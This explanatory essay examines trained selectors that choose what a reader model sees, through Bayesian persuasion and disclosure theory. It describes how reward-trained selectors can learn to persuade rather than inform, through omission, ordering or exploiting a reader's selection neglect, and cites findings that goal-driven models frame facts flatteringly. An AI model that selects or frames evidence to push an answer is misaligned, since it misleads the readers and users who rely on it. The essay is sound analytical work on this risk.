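# When an AI learns to choose what another model reads: does it persuade or inform?

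## How one model comes to choose what another reads

Many AI systems that answer questions split the work between two language models. One model, the selector, chooses the text that the other, the reader, answers from. This text is called the reader's context. Developers do this because long inputs cost more and can make answers worse. The AI company Anthropic, in *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, describes "context rot", in which models recall their input less accurately as it gets longer.

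Developers often train the selector by trial and error, scoring each choice by whether the reader then answers correctly. The score rises when the selector supplies what the reader needs to work out the answer, but also when it supplies text that pushes the reader towards the expected answer without giving evidence for it. When the expected answer is right, these two cases are hard to tell apart. The difference matters much more when nobody knows the right answer, or when whoever runs the selector prefers a particular one. Economists have long studied a similar problem, in which an informed sender decides what a receiver gets to see.

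### One question from start to finish

Selectors are most often used in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system looks up documents when it receives a question and gives them to a language model, so the model does not have to rely only on what it learned in training.

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) pairs contentious questions, such as whether aspartame, the sweetener in many diet drinks, causes cancer, with retrieved paragraphs for yes and for no. To answer such a question, the system starts with a collection of documents already cut into short passages. A retriever, usually a fast and fairly crude search program, returns the passages that most resemble the question. The selector keeps a few of these, and the reader receives them with the question and writes an answer.

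Suppose the retriever returns these six passages and the selector has room for two:

- In 2023 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classed aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic to humans", on limited evidence.
- IARC's classes grade the evidence that a substance can cause cancer at all. They do not give the risk at any particular dose.
- JECFA, the expert committee on food additives of two UN agencies, kept its daily limit at 40 mg per kilogram of body weight. An adult of 70 kg would need more than 9 to 14 cans of diet drink a day to exceed it.
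- JECFA found the evidence linking aspartame to cancer in humans unconvincing.
- In a French study of 100,000 adults, people who consumed more artificial sweeteners had a slightly higher cancer risk.
- The French study could not prove that aspartame was the cause.

The first four come from IARC and JECFA's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023), and the last two from an article that *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* uses as an example.

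If the selector keeps IARC's classification and the French result, the reader will probably lean towards yes. If it keeps the two JECFA passages, the reader will probably answer with an unqualified no. If it keeps IARC's classification and JECFA's verdict on the human evidence, the reader has a fair chance of reporting a possible hazard supported by weak evidence. All three selections consist of true passages, but the first two mislead by omission. Evidence can also be missing from the collection before the selector chooses from it. In September 2026 the European Food Safety Authority confirmed the 40 mg limit after examining the studies published since 2013, as Gavilán and Muniesa report in *La EFSA confirma la seguridad del aspartamo en los niveles actuales*. A collection assembled in August would not include this confirmation.

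### The forms selectors take

The simplest selector is a reranker, a model that scores each retrieved passage for relevance and keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. The fixed number is a weakness because some questions need one passage and others need eight. In *Context-Picker*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to read the question together with all the candidates and return a list of passage numbers, of whatever length the question requires. On a benchmark of questions about very long conversations, the reader answered 70.6% correctly with the selected passages, compared with 62.2% when it received the top 100. They rewarded the selector for how well its picks covered a set of passages that they had found beforehand to be enough for a correct answer, so the reward did not depend on what the reader answered at the time.

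Compressors work on smaller units of text. *EffComp* (Tungsununtham, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2026) describes one that marks each sentence of the retrieved documents as keep or drop and passes on the kept sentences word for word. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles, one version cut the text to about a fortieth of its length, and the reader's accuracy rose slightly, from 34.6% to 36.3%. On a similar benchmark, 2WikiMultiHopQA, the same version lowered accuracy from 29.1% to 25.0%, so the dropped sentences are sometimes useful.

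A third kind of selector chooses records of earlier attempts for agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. *MEMCOMPOSER* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one, MemComposer, that looks at ten stored experiences and decides which to show the agent and in what order. On simulated customer-service tasks, it raised a small agent's average success rate from 33.5% without memories to 50.8%. In tests with a second agent, four fixed rules for ordering the same memories did worse than MemComposer's order by 6.1 percentage points on average, so the order of a context can matter as well as its contents. Training also made MemComposer less inclined to pick records of past successes, and a flawed record can still be informative. In one case, it chose a record in which the agent had got a price difference wrong, and success rose from none of four attempts to all four because the record also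 showed how to carry out an exchange.

Orchestrators have the widest powers. An orchestrator breaks a large task into pieces and gives each to a sub-agent, which knows only what the orchestrator passes on. In *AOrchestra*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of that choice by changing only the context that sub-agents received on 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. They report 86% correct when sub-agents got an instruction and no context, 84% when they inherited everything, and 96% when the orchestrator curated the context. These totals don't match the paper's scores by difficulty level, which work out to 42, 42 and 46 correct answers, or 84%, 84% and 92%. Curation does best on both sets of figures, but on the second it leads by only four questions out of 50, which is weak evidence for a general rule. It is more striking that full context did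 no better than none.

A model can also choose what it will itself read later. When a session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, nears the limit of what the model can take in, the model summarises the history and continues from the summary. Anthropic warns that summarising too aggressively loses details whose importance only becomes clear later.

### Rewards, and readers that stay fixed or learn

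In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a program turns the result into a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely without showing the model a correct one. Xie and colleagues had MemComposer propose several lists of memories for the same task, let the agent attempt the task repeatedly with each list, and reinforced the lists that scored above the group's average. Most of that score was the agent's success rate, with deductions for long lists and badly formatted output. A reward computed from the reader's final result, rather than from the quality of the context, is called an outcome reward.

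Ruan and colleagues instead used supervised fine-tuning, training a small orchestrator to imitate about 2,000 recorded runs by a stronger model.

Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever behavior raises the score, including behavior its designers did not want. Tungsununtham and colleagues removed from their training set every question that the reader could answer without any context. Training on those questions would have rewarded the compressor for discarding every sentence, since the reader would be right anyway and shorter contexts scored higher.

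In most of these systems the reader is frozen, meaning its parameters stay fixed while the selector learns. The selector can therefore adapt to the reader's habits, good and bad, without the reader learning to allow for the selector's. A selector that had learned only one reader's quirks should be of little use to another reader, but Xie and colleagues found that MemComposer also helped agents it had not trained with. This suggests that at least part of what it learned was how useful the memories were.

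The alternative is to train both models together. Song, Long and Chang (2026), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem*, updated a reranker and a reader on one shared reward, which was 1 if the response contained the correct answer and 0 otherwise. On PopQA, the set of factual questions they trained on, the reader scored 71.2%, against 62.3% for the same model with ordinary retrieval and no training. On ASQA, a benchmark that also scores how well the cited passages support the answer, the trained pair got more answers right than the untrained system (45.8% against 40.0%), but its citation recall, roughly how much of the answer the citations support, was lower (48.9 against 66.4). Song and colleagues attribute their weak ASQA results to the benchmark requiring answers that combine several sources, which their training questions did not. That may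 well be the main cause, but the shared reward also didn't depend on whether the passages supported the answer, so training gave the models no incentive to maintain that support. Two models that learn together could in principle also develop private signals, which a frozen reader has no opportunity to learn.

### Informing and persuading

A selection is informative if it makes the reader's beliefs more accurate on average, whatever the true answer is, and persuasive if it makes a particular answer more likely, whether or not it is true.

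Persuasion in this sense is easy to measure. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, score a context by how far it moves a model's probabilities towards a chosen target answer. In the simplest version of their score, for a question q, a context c and a target answer a, this comes to

P(a | q, c) − P(a | q),

the probability of the target with the context minus its probability without. They tried it on contexts such as the statement that Brazil's official language is French. Neither truth nor purpose appears in the formula. "Persuade" is used in the same way here, for the effect that a selection rule has on a reader. A selector can be persuasive without anything that deserves the name of an intention, because training may simply have reinforced the choices that moved the answer.

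One selector can move a reader's answers further than another and still leave them less accurate. In an invented example, a reader faces yes-or-no questions, half of them with the true answer yes, and starts each at 50%. One selector always finds passages for yes and moves the reader to 90% yes. Another moves the reader to 75% on whichever answer is true. The Brier score, a standard measure of a forecast's error, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The reader's average error is 0.25 with no context. The second selector lowers it to about 0.06, and the first raises it to 0.41.

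The same selection often both persuades and informs, since a passage that settles a question persuades the reader by informing it. This makes the two hard to tell apart in ordinary training, where only the correct answer earns the reward. One way to separate them is to assign the selector a wrong answer and see whether its selections succeed as well as they do for the correct one.

Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) built an early version of this test in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*. They gave each selector one possible answer to an exam question, right or wrong, and had it quote the sentences most likely to convince a second model of that answer. If selectors succeed as often with wrong answers as with right ones, the second model's agreement doesn't indicate whether an answer is true. If they mostly fail with wrong answers, something in the available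 evidence is limiting them.

Wrong answers often start out less plausible than right ones, so the fair comparison is how much the selected evidence raises the choice of each above its rate with no evidence. In one of the exam sets, people who saw the question without any selected sentence already chose the assigned answer 52.5% of the time when it was right and 15.8% when it was wrong. On SQuAD, a dataset where many questions have only one plausible candidate in the passage, selectors learned to convince the model only of the correct answer, which reflects the passages more than any honesty in the selectors. The test also measures only what a selector can do when assigned a wrong answer, not how often a deployed selector ends up pushing one.

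Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran a similar test using current language models, with people as the readers. The models argued in conversation for an assigned answer to a reasoning question. When participants received no feedback, an adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive, which would still be a bad result for the participants.

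### Quoting and writing

Those advisers could write whatever they liked, while the selectors of Perez and colleagues could only quote. A selector that can only quote cannot invent a study, but it can still mislead by leaving things out, by its choice of order, or by separating a sentence from the one that qualifies it. Tungsununtham and colleagues argue for keeping sentences word for word partly because compressors that write their own summaries may fabricate details or answer the question themselves. When a compressor answers the question, the reader is no longer weighing evidence and may just be repeating the compressor's conclusion.

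A selector that writes also controls the wording, and current models seem to use that control. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 model configurations on 160 scenarios, each with six true facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse. For each scenario, every configuration wrote one neutral summary and one on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to sign up. The goal hardly changed which facts the summaries included. The largest average shift in coverage was 0.03, on a scale where dropping one adverse fact counts for 0.33. But the goal did move favourable facts forward, and it led every configuration to describe the facts in more flattering terms.

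The six short facts in *JANUS* fit easily into a summary, so the models had little need to drop any. Their results therefore don't show that models rarely mislead by omission. A passage picker with thirty candidates and room for three has to leave most of them out, and it can't change the wording of those it keeps. Results from models that write their own text are thus a poor guide to selectors that only quote, and vice versa.

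## What a sender can achieve when the reader knows its rule

A selector can influence a reader's answers even when the reader knows the selector's rule and discounts every context accordingly. Knowing the rule means knowing which passages the selector keeps when the evidence points to yes, which it keeps when the evidence points to no, and how often it sends the same ones in both cases. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a sender can change how often a receiver acts as the sender wishes, even when the receiver reasons perfectly and knows the sender's rule. In the paper's main example, the sender gets twice as many favourable decisions as it would if it fully revealed the truth.

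### The model

The model has a sender, a receiver and something uncertain about the world. Each way the uncertain thing could turn out is a state, ω. Sender and receiver start from the same probabilities for the states, the prior μ₀. The sender picks a rule π(s | ω), which gives the probability of each message s in each state. For a selector, π is the selection rule and s is the context. The receiver knows the rule, sees one message and works out a posterior, the probability of each state given that message:

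μ_s(ω) = π(s | ω) μ₀(ω) / Σ_ω′ π(s | ω′) μ₀(ω′).

The sender commits to its rule before learning anything about the state, and sends whatever message the rule produces. The receiver then takes the action with the best expected result by its own standard, and breaks ties in the sender's favour.

Bayes's rule puts only one restriction on what the sender can do to the receiver's beliefs. The posteriors, weighted by how often each message occurs, must average to the prior:

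Σ_s P(s) μ_s = μ₀.

Kamenica and Gentzkow call this condition Bayes plausibility. They also prove the converse, that any set of posteriors that averages to the prior can be produced by some rule. The sender can therefore choose how to spread the receiver's beliefs around the prior without considering messages.

This condition rules out the hypothetical selector from the previous section, which always found passages for yes and moved its reader from 50% to 90%. If the selector sends passages for yes whatever the truth is, they give the reader no information about the answer, and a reader that knew the rule would stay at 50%. The condition also applies to the score of Nguyen and colleagues, which measures how far a context raises the probability of a target answer. If a reader has an accurate prior and knows the rule, these shifts average to zero over many questions. An average score well above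 zero therefore means that the reader either started with the wrong probabilities or failed to allow for the rule.

### The prosecutor and the judge

A prosecutor wants convictions, while a judge wants correct verdicts. The judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, and so convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, and must by law report the full outcome.

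Without an investigation the judge acquits everyone, since innocence is more likely than guilt. An investigation that always uncovers the truth leads to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and also for 3/7 of the innocent ones:

π("guilty" | guilty) = 1 and π("guilty" | innocent) = 3/7.

Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. All 30 get the result "guilty", and so do 30 of the 70 innocent defendants. The judge knows this and works out that a defendant with the result "guilty" is guilty with probability 30/60, or 0.5, which is just enough to convict. The other 40 defendants are certainly innocent and go free. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

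The fraction 3/7 is the largest that works. If the investigation returned "guilty" for a fraction x of the innocent, the posterior probability of guilt after that result would be 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x). This falls below 0.5 when x exceeds 3/7, and the judge would then acquit everyone again.

The prosecutor's investigation does not make the judge more accurate. With no investigation, the judge acquits all 100 defendants and is right in 70 cases. With the prosecutor's investigation, all 40 acquittals and 30 of the 60 convictions are correct, so the total is still 70. A full investigation would have made all 100 verdicts correct, but the prosecutor's version raises convictions from 0 to 60 without adding any correct verdicts. It also changes the kind of error, from acquitting 30 guilty people to sending 30 innocent people to prison.

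The judge's beliefs become more accurate on average, with the average Brier score falling from 0.21 to 0.15. All of the improvement comes from guilty defendants, for whom the error falls from 0.49 to 0.25. For innocent defendants, it rises slightly, from 0.09 to about 0.11. This selection is therefore not informative, because an informative selection has to make beliefs more accurate whatever the true answer is.

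### When a sender reveals everything, nothing or part

To find the sender's best rule in general, Kamenica and Gentzkow plot the sender's expected payoff, v̂(μ), against the receiver's belief, μ. A rule that leads to two posteriors gives the sender an average of the payoffs at those beliefs. On the plot, this average lies on the straight line between the two points, directly above the prior, μ₀. The sender's best payoff is therefore the highest value that any such line reaches above the prior. The highest values for all possible priors form the concave closure V, the smallest concave function that never lies below v̂. The best rule gives the sender V(μ₀), and the sender gains from persuasion exactly when V(μ₀) > v̂(μ₀).

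The prosecutor's v̂ is 0 when the probability of guilt, μ, is below 0.5, and 1 otherwise. Its concave closure, V, rises in a straight line from 0 at μ = 0 to 1 at μ = 0.5, so V(μ) = 2μ in that range. At the prior of 0.3, this gives 0.6, the conviction rate found above.

How much the sender reveals depends on the shape of v̂. If it is convex (curving upwards), the sender gains from spreading the receiver's beliefs as widely as possible and reveals everything. If it is concave, any spread lowers the sender's expected payoff, so the sender reveals nothing. The prosecutor's v̂ is a step, which is neither, and the prosecutor reveals part of the information. Under the optimal rule in such cases, the receiver takes the action the sender likes least only when certain that it is right. When the receiver takes an action the sender likes better, it is typically indifferent between that action and another.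 A car salesman following this rule would tell some customers that the car is wrong for them, and so gain just enough credibility to sell to the rest.

In a lobbying example, the sender reveals either everything or nothing. A politician wants to set the socially best policy, ω. A lobbyist, who can fund a study of ω, would like the policy αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is some extreme position and α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the lobbyist's ideal responds to the facts. Apart from terms that no study can change on average, the lobbyist's payoff is (2α − 1)(E[ω])², where E[ω] is the politician's estimate after the study. This is convex when α is above 1/2, so the lobbyist funds a fully revealing study, and concave when α is below 1/2, so the lobbyist funds none. The choice doesn't depend on how extreme ω* is, so a large conflict between sender and receiver need not reduce what the sender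 reveals, as long as α is above 1/2.

A language model that must pick one answer from a short list is more like the judge than the politician, because it has a finite number of actions. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender facing such a receiver can gain from persuasion at almost any prior, as long as there is some information the sender would want to share. We should therefore expect a sender that wants a particular answer from the model to disclose only part of its information.

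### Why the receiver does not lose on average

The judge gained nothing from the investigation but lost nothing either, and no other rule could have made the judge worse off. The receiver can always ignore the message and take the action that looked best beforehand. Acting on the message can only improve on that:

Σ_s P(s) max_a E[u(a, ω) | s] ≥ max_a Σ_s P(s) E[u(a, ω) | s] = max_a E[u(a, ω)].

Here u(a, ω) is the receiver's payoff from action a in state ω. On the left, the receiver picks the best action after each message. In the middle, it has to use one action for all messages, as if it had received none.

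The argument assumes that the receiver's prior is accurate, that the receiver knows the rule and updates on it correctly, and that reading the message does not itself make the receiver worse off. The last assumption can fail for language models because of context rot. The protection also holds only on average across cases, so it did not help the 30 innocent people whom the judge convicted. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms its receivers, they are probably not fully rational.

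The argument also does not imply that a receiver always benefits from being better informed in other ways. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when disclosing evidence is costly, additional senders or better outside information can leave a receiver worse off, because each sender may respond by disclosing less.

A receiver who can make binding promises can gain much more from the sender's information. Suppose the judge still weighs both errors equally but promises to convict only when at least 90% certain of guilt. The highest conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve then drops to 0.3/0.9, or one in three, and about 97% of verdicts are correct. If the judge promises to acquit at anything short of certainty, the prosecutor can do no better than reveal everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that full disclosure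 is always an equilibrium when both sides can commit and one of the receiver's actions is worst for the sender. The promise has to be binding because a judge who sees a 60% chance of guilt would prefer to convict.

### Cheap talk

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives the sender more than commitment does. Other forms can give far less. Suppose the prosecutor first learns whether the defendant is guilty and may then tell the judge anything, without penalty and with no way for the judge to check it. Economists call this cheap talk. If some statement led to a conviction, the prosecutor would make it about every defendant. The statement would then carry no information, and the judge would acquit everyone.

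Cheap talk can still be useful when the two sides want similar things. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a sender who knows a number and a receiver who must act on it. They showed that in equilibrium the sender reports only which of several intervals contains the number, and that the receiver does better when the two sides' preferences are closer. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found and fixed errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, so the theorem still holds.

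In a standard version of the model, the number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants an action equal to the number, and the sender wants one that is higher by b. When b is 1/20, the sender in the most informative equilibrium reports only whether the number is below 2/15, between 2/15 and 7/15, or above 7/15. With more intervals, the sender would sometimes gain by claiming the next interval up, so the receiver would stop believing the reports. When b is 1/4 or more, the sender can't convey any information. For every b, there is also an equilibrium in which the sender sends messages unrelated to the number and the receiver ignores them.

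A sender in the prosecutor's position can't reach the commitment payoff through more elaborate arrangements either. *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (2023) proves that if a sender can't get that payoff from one round of cheap talk, it can't get it from several rounds, a noisy channel or a neutral mediator.

### Evidence that can be checked

According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theoretical work on direct communication assumes either cheap talk or verifiable information, which a sender can withhold but not falsify. The receiver does far better when the information is verifiable.

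Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses boxes of apples to show why a seller who cannot lie ends up disclosing everything. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. The seller may leave the box unlabelled or use a vague label such as "at least six", but may not write anything false. Suppose buyers assumed that unlabelled boxes held 50 apples on average. Every seller with more than 50 would then do better to label the box. If all numbers are equally common, the remaining unlabelled boxes would hold about 25 on average, so sellers with more than 25 would label theirs too. This continues until buyers assume an unlabelled box is empty. Similarly, buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have written "at least seven". The result holds even for a monopolist whom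 buyers have never dealt with before and never will again.

Milgrom's proof in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) uses the averaging condition from the persuasion model. A seller can always disclose everything, so no seller will accept a lower estimate of quality than full disclosure would produce. This means the buyer's estimates are never too low. They can't be too high either, because a buyer who reasons correctly must be right on average.

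In the prosecutor's case, suppose proof of guilt exists for guilty defendants and cannot exist for innocent ones. A prosecutor who has learned the truth shows the proof whenever it exists, and the judge takes its absence as a sign of innocence. The table compares the results for the same defendants and judge.

| What the prosecutor can do | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Send no message | 0% | 70% |
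| Learn the truth, then say anything | 0% | 70% |
| Learn the truth, then withhold proof but not fake it | 30% | 100% |
| Commit to a rule that the judge knows | 60% | 70% |

In this example, the judge does best when the prosecutor can neither fake evidence nor commit to a selection rule. Committing to a fixed, published rule helps the prosecutor and leaves the judge worse off, so such a rule is not always a safeguard.

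### When unravelling fails

Unravelling depends on every better-than-average sender having a reason to stand out, and that reason can disappear when the receiver has only a few actions. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that when a buyer can only buy or not buy, a seller with an excellent product may not mind being taken for a seller with a decent one. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the buyer will buy only if expected quality is at least 0.75. With full disclosure, a quarter of sellers make a sale. But if every seller in the top half states only that quality is "at least 0.5", expected quality is exactly 0.75 and half of all sellers make a sale. Buyers are then no better off than if they bought nothing. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, and which one occurs depends on how buyers interpret vague statements.

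These sellers could not have got more than half the market with any commitment. Titova and Zhang prove that with two actions and finely graded states, verifiable evidence gives the sender as much as commitment would, at least in the sender's best equilibrium. The prosecutor's case is an exception because it has only two states. The optimal rule there treats identical innocent defendants differently, using a lottery that comes out "guilty" 3 times in 7. A prosecutor who chose the message after learning the truth would never follow the lottery the other 4 times.

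Silence also no longer reveals bad news when the sender may have nothing to disclose, because a buyer who sees no label can't tell whether the seller has bad news or no news. Economists have known this since the 1980s, and later work found that unravelling can also fail when the information has several dimensions, as *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) notes in its survey of the literature. When quality is too expensive to describe or verify, buyers can't tell sellers apart, although Grossman shows that a warranty against breakdowns can take the place of disclosure.

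For passage selectors, the most important reason full disclosure fails is that the reader can take in only part of the evidence. Milgrom points out that full disclosure depends on the buyer being able to verify statements like "I have reported everything I know". He also analyses a buyer who can take in only k of the seller's N pieces of data. In the equilibrium he finds, the seller shows the k most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that every hidden piece is no better than the worst one shown. The buyer isn't misled but still learns less than the seller could have told them.

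Haghtalab and colleagues study the limiting case, in which the sender may pass on only one piece of evidence. The sender holds n true but noisy observations, which they call anecdotes. Both sides want the receiver's action to follow the truth, but the sender would like it shifted by a fixed amount. Without commitment, a sender with many anecdotes sends something close to the most extreme one, even when the shift is small. The receiver corrects for the bias, so the sender gains nothing from it, and both lose precision because extreme anecdotes are a less reliable guide to the truth. For example, with 100 anecdotes whose errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the highest leaves an error of about 0.43 after correction, while the one nearest their average leaves about 0.10. When extreme errors are common, the receiver may prefer a like-minded sender with few anecdotes to a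 well-informed one with different preferences.

When the same sender commits to a rule, it picks the most representative anecdote, however large the shift. No rule can change the receiver's average estimate, so the sender can only make that estimate more precise. Commitment therefore helps the receiver here, although it hurt the judge. This is because the sender of anecdotes does better when the receiver's action follows the truth, while the prosecutor wants a conviction in every case.

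### The commitment payoff without commitment

A sender who can't commit can sometimes do as well as one who can, even with only two states, if it chooses what to investigate before knowing the truth. In one variant of Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender sees the result privately and can hide it, but the receiver knows which investigation took place and can verify anything the sender shows. The outcomes are the same as with commitment. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) drops the requirement that the receiver know what the sender investigated. The sender still gets the full commitment payoff if every type of sender has some message that no lower type could send.

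In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, a University of Toronto working paper, Arieli and Stewart (2025) assume the receiver knows even less. Chance decides how many experiments the sender can run, and only the sender learns the number. The sender designs the experiments, sees all the results and shows whichever ones it likes, each with the design that produced it. The receiver can't tell how many results stayed hidden. Arieli and Stewart prove that the sender can still reach the full commitment payoff in equilibrium, on two conditions. The sender must always be able to run at least one experiment. The receiver must also have a "punishing" action to threaten, one that the sender never prefers to the actions the optimal rule would bring about. A sender who wants the same thing in every state, like the prosecutor, always meets the second condition.

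In their main example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the buyer adopts it if they are at least 75% confident that it is good. With commitment, the seller would use a test that every good product and a third of bad products pass, and the buyer would adopt two times in three. Now suppose that the seller has one try with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, and so on. The seller uses a stricter test, which every good product but only a fifth of bad products pass, repeats it as often as possible and shows the buyer one pass if there is one. If the test had been run only once, a pass would mean that the product is good with probability 83%. But with repeated tries, a third of bad products pass at least once, so the buyer, who allows for this, is exactly 75% confident and adopts as often as before.

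This closely matches a passage picker that searches many candidates and shows one. It suggests that selective disclosure doesn't have to mislead a reader who understands it, and that hiding results can leave a sender no worse off than full commitment would. But the result only establishes that such an equilibrium exists, and there may be others. The equilibrium also relies on the receiver responding to any unexpected kind of evidence with the punishing action, even if that evidence settles the matter. Arieli and Stewart report that Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, using a related model and a stricter definition of equilibrium, found conditions under which the sender cannot get the commitment payoff.

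The exact result also fails if the sender might have nothing to show and the optimal rule leaves the receiver certain after bad news, as it does in both the product example and the prosecutor's case. Some silence would then come from senders without results, so the receiver could no longer be certain after it. In the product example, the loss is small if the chance of having no results is small, because a seller without results only misses a sale.

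### How well a trained selector fits the theory

A selector usually doesn't know the true answer, but the theory doesn't require it to. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest defining the state as the result of the most informative signal the sender could generate. For a selector, that would be the evidence in the full set of retrieved passages. The selection rule then determines how much of that evidence the reader gets, and comparing that reader with an ideal reader who sees every passage makes sense even when the passages are wrong.

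Quoted passages resemble verifiable evidence because the reader can rely on the quoted words being in the collection, though not on their being true. The reader normally can't verify that the selector has left out nothing important, and full unravelling needs that too. Summaries written by the selector are closer to cheap talk, unless the reader can check them against their sources.

Because of the length limit, even an honest selector has to leave passages out. In the aspartame example, the selector had six passages and room for two, so the absence of a passage is weak evidence of bias by itself. A reader reasoning like Milgrom's buyer would assume that the four missing passages were less favourable to the selector's preferred answer than the two it received, but it would need to know which answer the selector preferred and that there were other passages to choose from. The limit also caps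 how informative a context can be, since even an honest selector can't settle a question with two passages if the question needs three.

In the standard model, a message matters only through how often it occurs in each state, so its wording makes no difference. In *Information Design with Large Language Models*, Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) add framing, a choice of language that shifts the receiver's prior in ways that needn't follow Bayes's rule. They show that under a fixed rule, a tiny shift in the prior can cause a jump in the sender's payoff. Under the prosecutor's rule, for example, if the judge's prior were 0.29 instead of 0.30, the result "guilty" would raise the probability of guilt to only 0.488, and the conviction rate would fall from 60% to zero. A sender facing an unfamiliar receiver would have to leave some margin, but a selector in training can query its frozen reader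 thousands of times to find where the reader's answer changes.

Commitment in the theory requires that the sender can't revise its rule after seeing a particular case, and that the receiver knows the rule. A selector with frozen weights meets the first condition, because it applies the same rule to every question once training ends. Training also resembles the sender's problem in the theory, because it looks for the rule with the highest average reward over many questions. For the second condition, Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of clinical trials, whose designs researchers must register before they enrol anyone. An existing reader gets no comparable disclosure when developers attach a newly trained selector to it. The prosecutor stops at 3/7 only because the judge would notice a larger fraction and acquit everyone. A frozen reader that doesn't know the rule can't react to a change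 in it, so nothing in training stops the selector at that point.

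## What goes wrong when the reader does not allow for selection

A reader that correctly accounts for the selection rule cannot, on average, be made worse off by reading the selected context. A frozen reader responds in fixed ways, such as how far its answer shifts when three passages agree, and training fits the selector to those responses whether or not they are sound. According to *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), a sender's best rule for choosing signals depends on how its receiver actually updates, and no single model of the receiver's errors gives the best signals in every situation.

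The most important error here is selection neglect, which means treating chosen evidence as if it were a random or complete sample. A reader can understand every passage correctly and still make this mistake by not accounting for how the passages were chosen.

### Ten test reports

Suppose ten laboratories have each tested a product. Each report is favourable with probability 0.7 if the product is good and 0.3 if it is bad, and half of all products are good. The selector can show three reports, and its goal is to get the reader to accept the product, so it shows three favourable reports whenever there are at least three.

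A naive reader treats the three reports as a random draw. Each report multiplies the reader's odds that the product is good by 0.7/0.3, so the odds rise from 1 to (0.7/0.3)³ ≈ 12.7, a probability of about 0.93.

A reader that knows the rule has to work out how often the selector could find three favourable reports among ten. For a good product, it almost always can (99.8% of the time). For a bad product, it fails only if the number of favourable reports is zero, one or two, so the probability of success is

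1 − 0.7¹⁰ − 10(0.3)(0.7)⁹ − 45(0.3)²(0.7)⁸ ≈ 0.617.

The probability that the product is good is then 0.998 / (0.998 + 0.617) ≈ 0.62. (Its closeness to 0.617 is a coincidence.) The two readers saw the same three true reports, but their estimates differ by 31 percentage points.

Now suppose the reader gains 1 by accepting a good product, loses 9 by accepting a bad one, and gets 0 by rejecting. Accepting is worthwhile only if the product is good with probability above 0.9. With no reports, the reader rejects everything and gets 0. The naive reader, at 0.93, accepts whenever it sees three favourable reports, and its average result is

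0.5 × 0.998 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.617 × 9 ≈ −2.3.

By its own estimate, it should have gained 0.27 from each product it accepted. The table compares this with what other readers would get.

| What the reader sees | Good products accepted | Bad products accepted | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reports | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Three random reports | 34% | 3% | +0.05 |
| Three selected reports, rule known | 0% | 0% | 0 |
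| Three selected reports, read as random | 99.8% | 62% | −2.28 |
| All ten reports | 65% | 1% | +0.28 |

The naive reader calculates correctly when reports are chosen at random, and it makes a small gain from them. It loses only when a selector with a preference chooses the reports, so a developer who tested it on randomly chosen evidence would find nothing wrong with it.

The harm from neglecting selection depends on the stakes. If the loss from accepting a bad product were 1 instead of 9, both readers would accept when shown three favourable reports, and both would gain 0.19 on average. The naive reader would be overconfident but would make the same decisions. Neglect lowers the reader's welfare when it makes the reader confident enough to accept something it should have rejected. The confidence needed to accept is usually higher when mistakes are more harmful.

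The problem also gets worse as the collection grows. With thirty reports to choose from, the selector can find three favourable ones for 99.8% of bad products. The naive reader still arrives at 0.93, because its calculation does not depend on how many reports it did not see. It now loses 3.99 on average, compared with the 4 it would lose by accepting every product unseen.

If the reader knew the selector's rule, showing three favourable reports whenever possible would get no products accepted, so the selector would have to be stricter. It could show three favourable reports only when at least six of the ten are favourable, and otherwise show an unfavourable one. A product shown with three favourable reports would then be good with probability 0.95, and the reader would accept 45% of products and gain 0.21 on average. With the naive reader, the looser rule of showing three favourable reports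 whenever possible gets 81% of products accepted, so training that rewards acceptances will move the selector towards it.

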